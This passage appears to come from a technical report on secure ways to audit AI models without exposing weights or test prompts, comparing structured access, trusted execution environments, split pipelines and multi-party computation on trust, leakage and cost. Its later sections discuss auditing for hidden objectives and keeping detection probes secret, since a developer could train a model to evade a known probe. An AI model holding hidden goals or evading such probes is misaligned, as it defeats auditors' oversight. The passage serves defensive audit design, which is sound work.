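A network of strangers saves on some of these costs and adds others. A panel of 15 participants who each spend a quarter of an hour on a vote costs only $375. But the network may have no organisation that can sign a contract, so its software has to provide the protections a contract would, and somebody has to check that software carefully.

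### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Possible tests | Whom the parties must trust | What a breach exposes | Largest model shown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Prompts only | Whoever serves the model, to serve the usual version | The tester's prompts | Any model in service | None |
| Structured access | Any test the holder agrees to run | The holder, to run the code honestly and keep the prompts private | Prompts, and weights if the results reveal too much | Llama 3.1 405B | 1–154%, depending on the tool |
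| TEE with GPUs | Any test in the approved software | The chip maker, the data centre and the software | All the weights and prompts | MiniMax-M2.7, on eight GPUs | Usually 1–39% |
| TEE without a GPU | As above, but slow for training | As above | As above | Llama2-70B | 14–110 times slower than a GPU |
| Pipeline with changing transforms | Prompts; the rest with help from stage holders | Enough honest holders in each stage | One stage, or the model if a thief collects matching stages | 1.5 billion parameters, simulated | About 3%, plus network delays |
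| MPC | Prompts and probes; fine-tuning untested at this size | Enough share holders not to collude and usually to follow the protocol | Nothing from too few shares, the model from enough | Mixtral 8x7B | About 1,800–33,000 times slower than a GPU |

The model sizes aren't equally strong evidence about auditing. Researchers have used structured access for interpretability work on very large models, while the largest TEE and MPC runs only measured speed. For the TEE without a GPU, Chrapek and colleagues had to spread Llama2-70B over two processors, and each token then took more than a fifth of a second.

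### Choosing an arrangement

These steps keep the parties from paying for access or protection that the audit doesn't need:

1. State the question so that a result could answer it. "Is the model safe?" is too vague, but "Does it answer more than 60% of these questions correctly?" will do.
2. Find the least access that could answer it. Less access exposes fewer secrets and needs fewer people's consent.
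3. List what each side would lose in a leak, and choose an arrangement whose trust assumption everyone accepts.
4. Estimate the cost. If it is too high, make the audit smaller before accepting weaker protection.

A public benchmark needs only prompts and answers. The questions aren't secret, so the auditor can buy ordinary queries from a company or a network of strangers without any special agreement from the holders. The main risk is that the model she tests isn't the one people use. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave measurably different answers from the published weights. If the score will affect a purchase or a legal duty, a TEE that signs both the audit result and later answers is worth the extra few dollars. She should also add some new questions, because a provider can recognise public ones.

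A secret test of hazardous capabilities needs much more protection. The questions have to stay private, which rules out ordinary queries to a pipeline. The tester also needs a copy of the model that doesn't refuse and that nobody can keep. A TEE with a GPU meets these needs if the holders and the tester can agree on a data centre. The software can train the copy, run the test, release one score and shut down.

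If the parties won't trust any chip maker, they can shrink the test until MPC becomes practical. A multiple-choice question needs only one output token. At Sigma's speed, 500 short questions would take about three hours once the keys are in place, or a day and a half including key delivery, and sending the keys would cost about $2,550. This would measure what the model knows, but not whether it can guide someone through a long and difficult task.

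A search for hidden objectives is the hardest audit to fit into a fixed arrangement, because the tester doesn't know in advance what to look for. She should start with control over the raw text, which worked best in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, and with the training data if it is public, before asking for activations or fine-tuning. If a company holds the model, structured access with a few detailed results each day lets her follow up surprises. In a network, the stage holders can run her tools, or they can assemble the model in a TEE and approve an investigator program that generates its own follow-up questions. MPC is too slow for this kind of exploration, but it could score finished transcripts, which need only one pass each. At 23 seconds a pass, 10,000 transcripts of 128 tokens would take less than three days, not counting key delivery.

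The tester can also combine arrangements. She might explore through structured access, settle on a final test, and run it once in a TEE so that nobody has to trust the holders' report. That way, she goes through slow attestation and approval only for the result that other people will rely on.

MPC can also protect a small probe while a TEE runs the large model. This makes sense if the tester's probe is a secret worth protecting, since a developer who obtained it could train a model to evade it. If the probe were in the TEE, a thief who broke the hardware would get it along with the weights. Instead, the parties could do the following:

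1. The TEE runs the model and splits each token's activations into two secret shares.
2. It sends one share to the tester's machine and the other to a machine the holders control.
3. The tester splits her probe's coefficients between the same machines.
4. The machines compute each score together and reveal only the score.

For a linear probe on 2 million tokens, the two machines would exchange about 131 gigabytes, and the TEE would send them about the same amount. At $0.02 per gigabyte, the two transfers together would cost roughly $5. The parties would still need to cap the number of different probes the auditor runs on each token.

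A small neural network used as a probe would cost more but looks affordable. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a network that makes a prediction in under 10 milliseconds with two-party MPC, using more than 10 megabytes of keys on each server. A probe of similar size would take up to 5.6 hours to score every token, and sending the keys would cost at least $800. Scoring each of the 10,000 answers once would take less than two minutes and cost about $4. That network's weights are public and only its input is secret, so hiding the probe as well would increase both the time and the cost.
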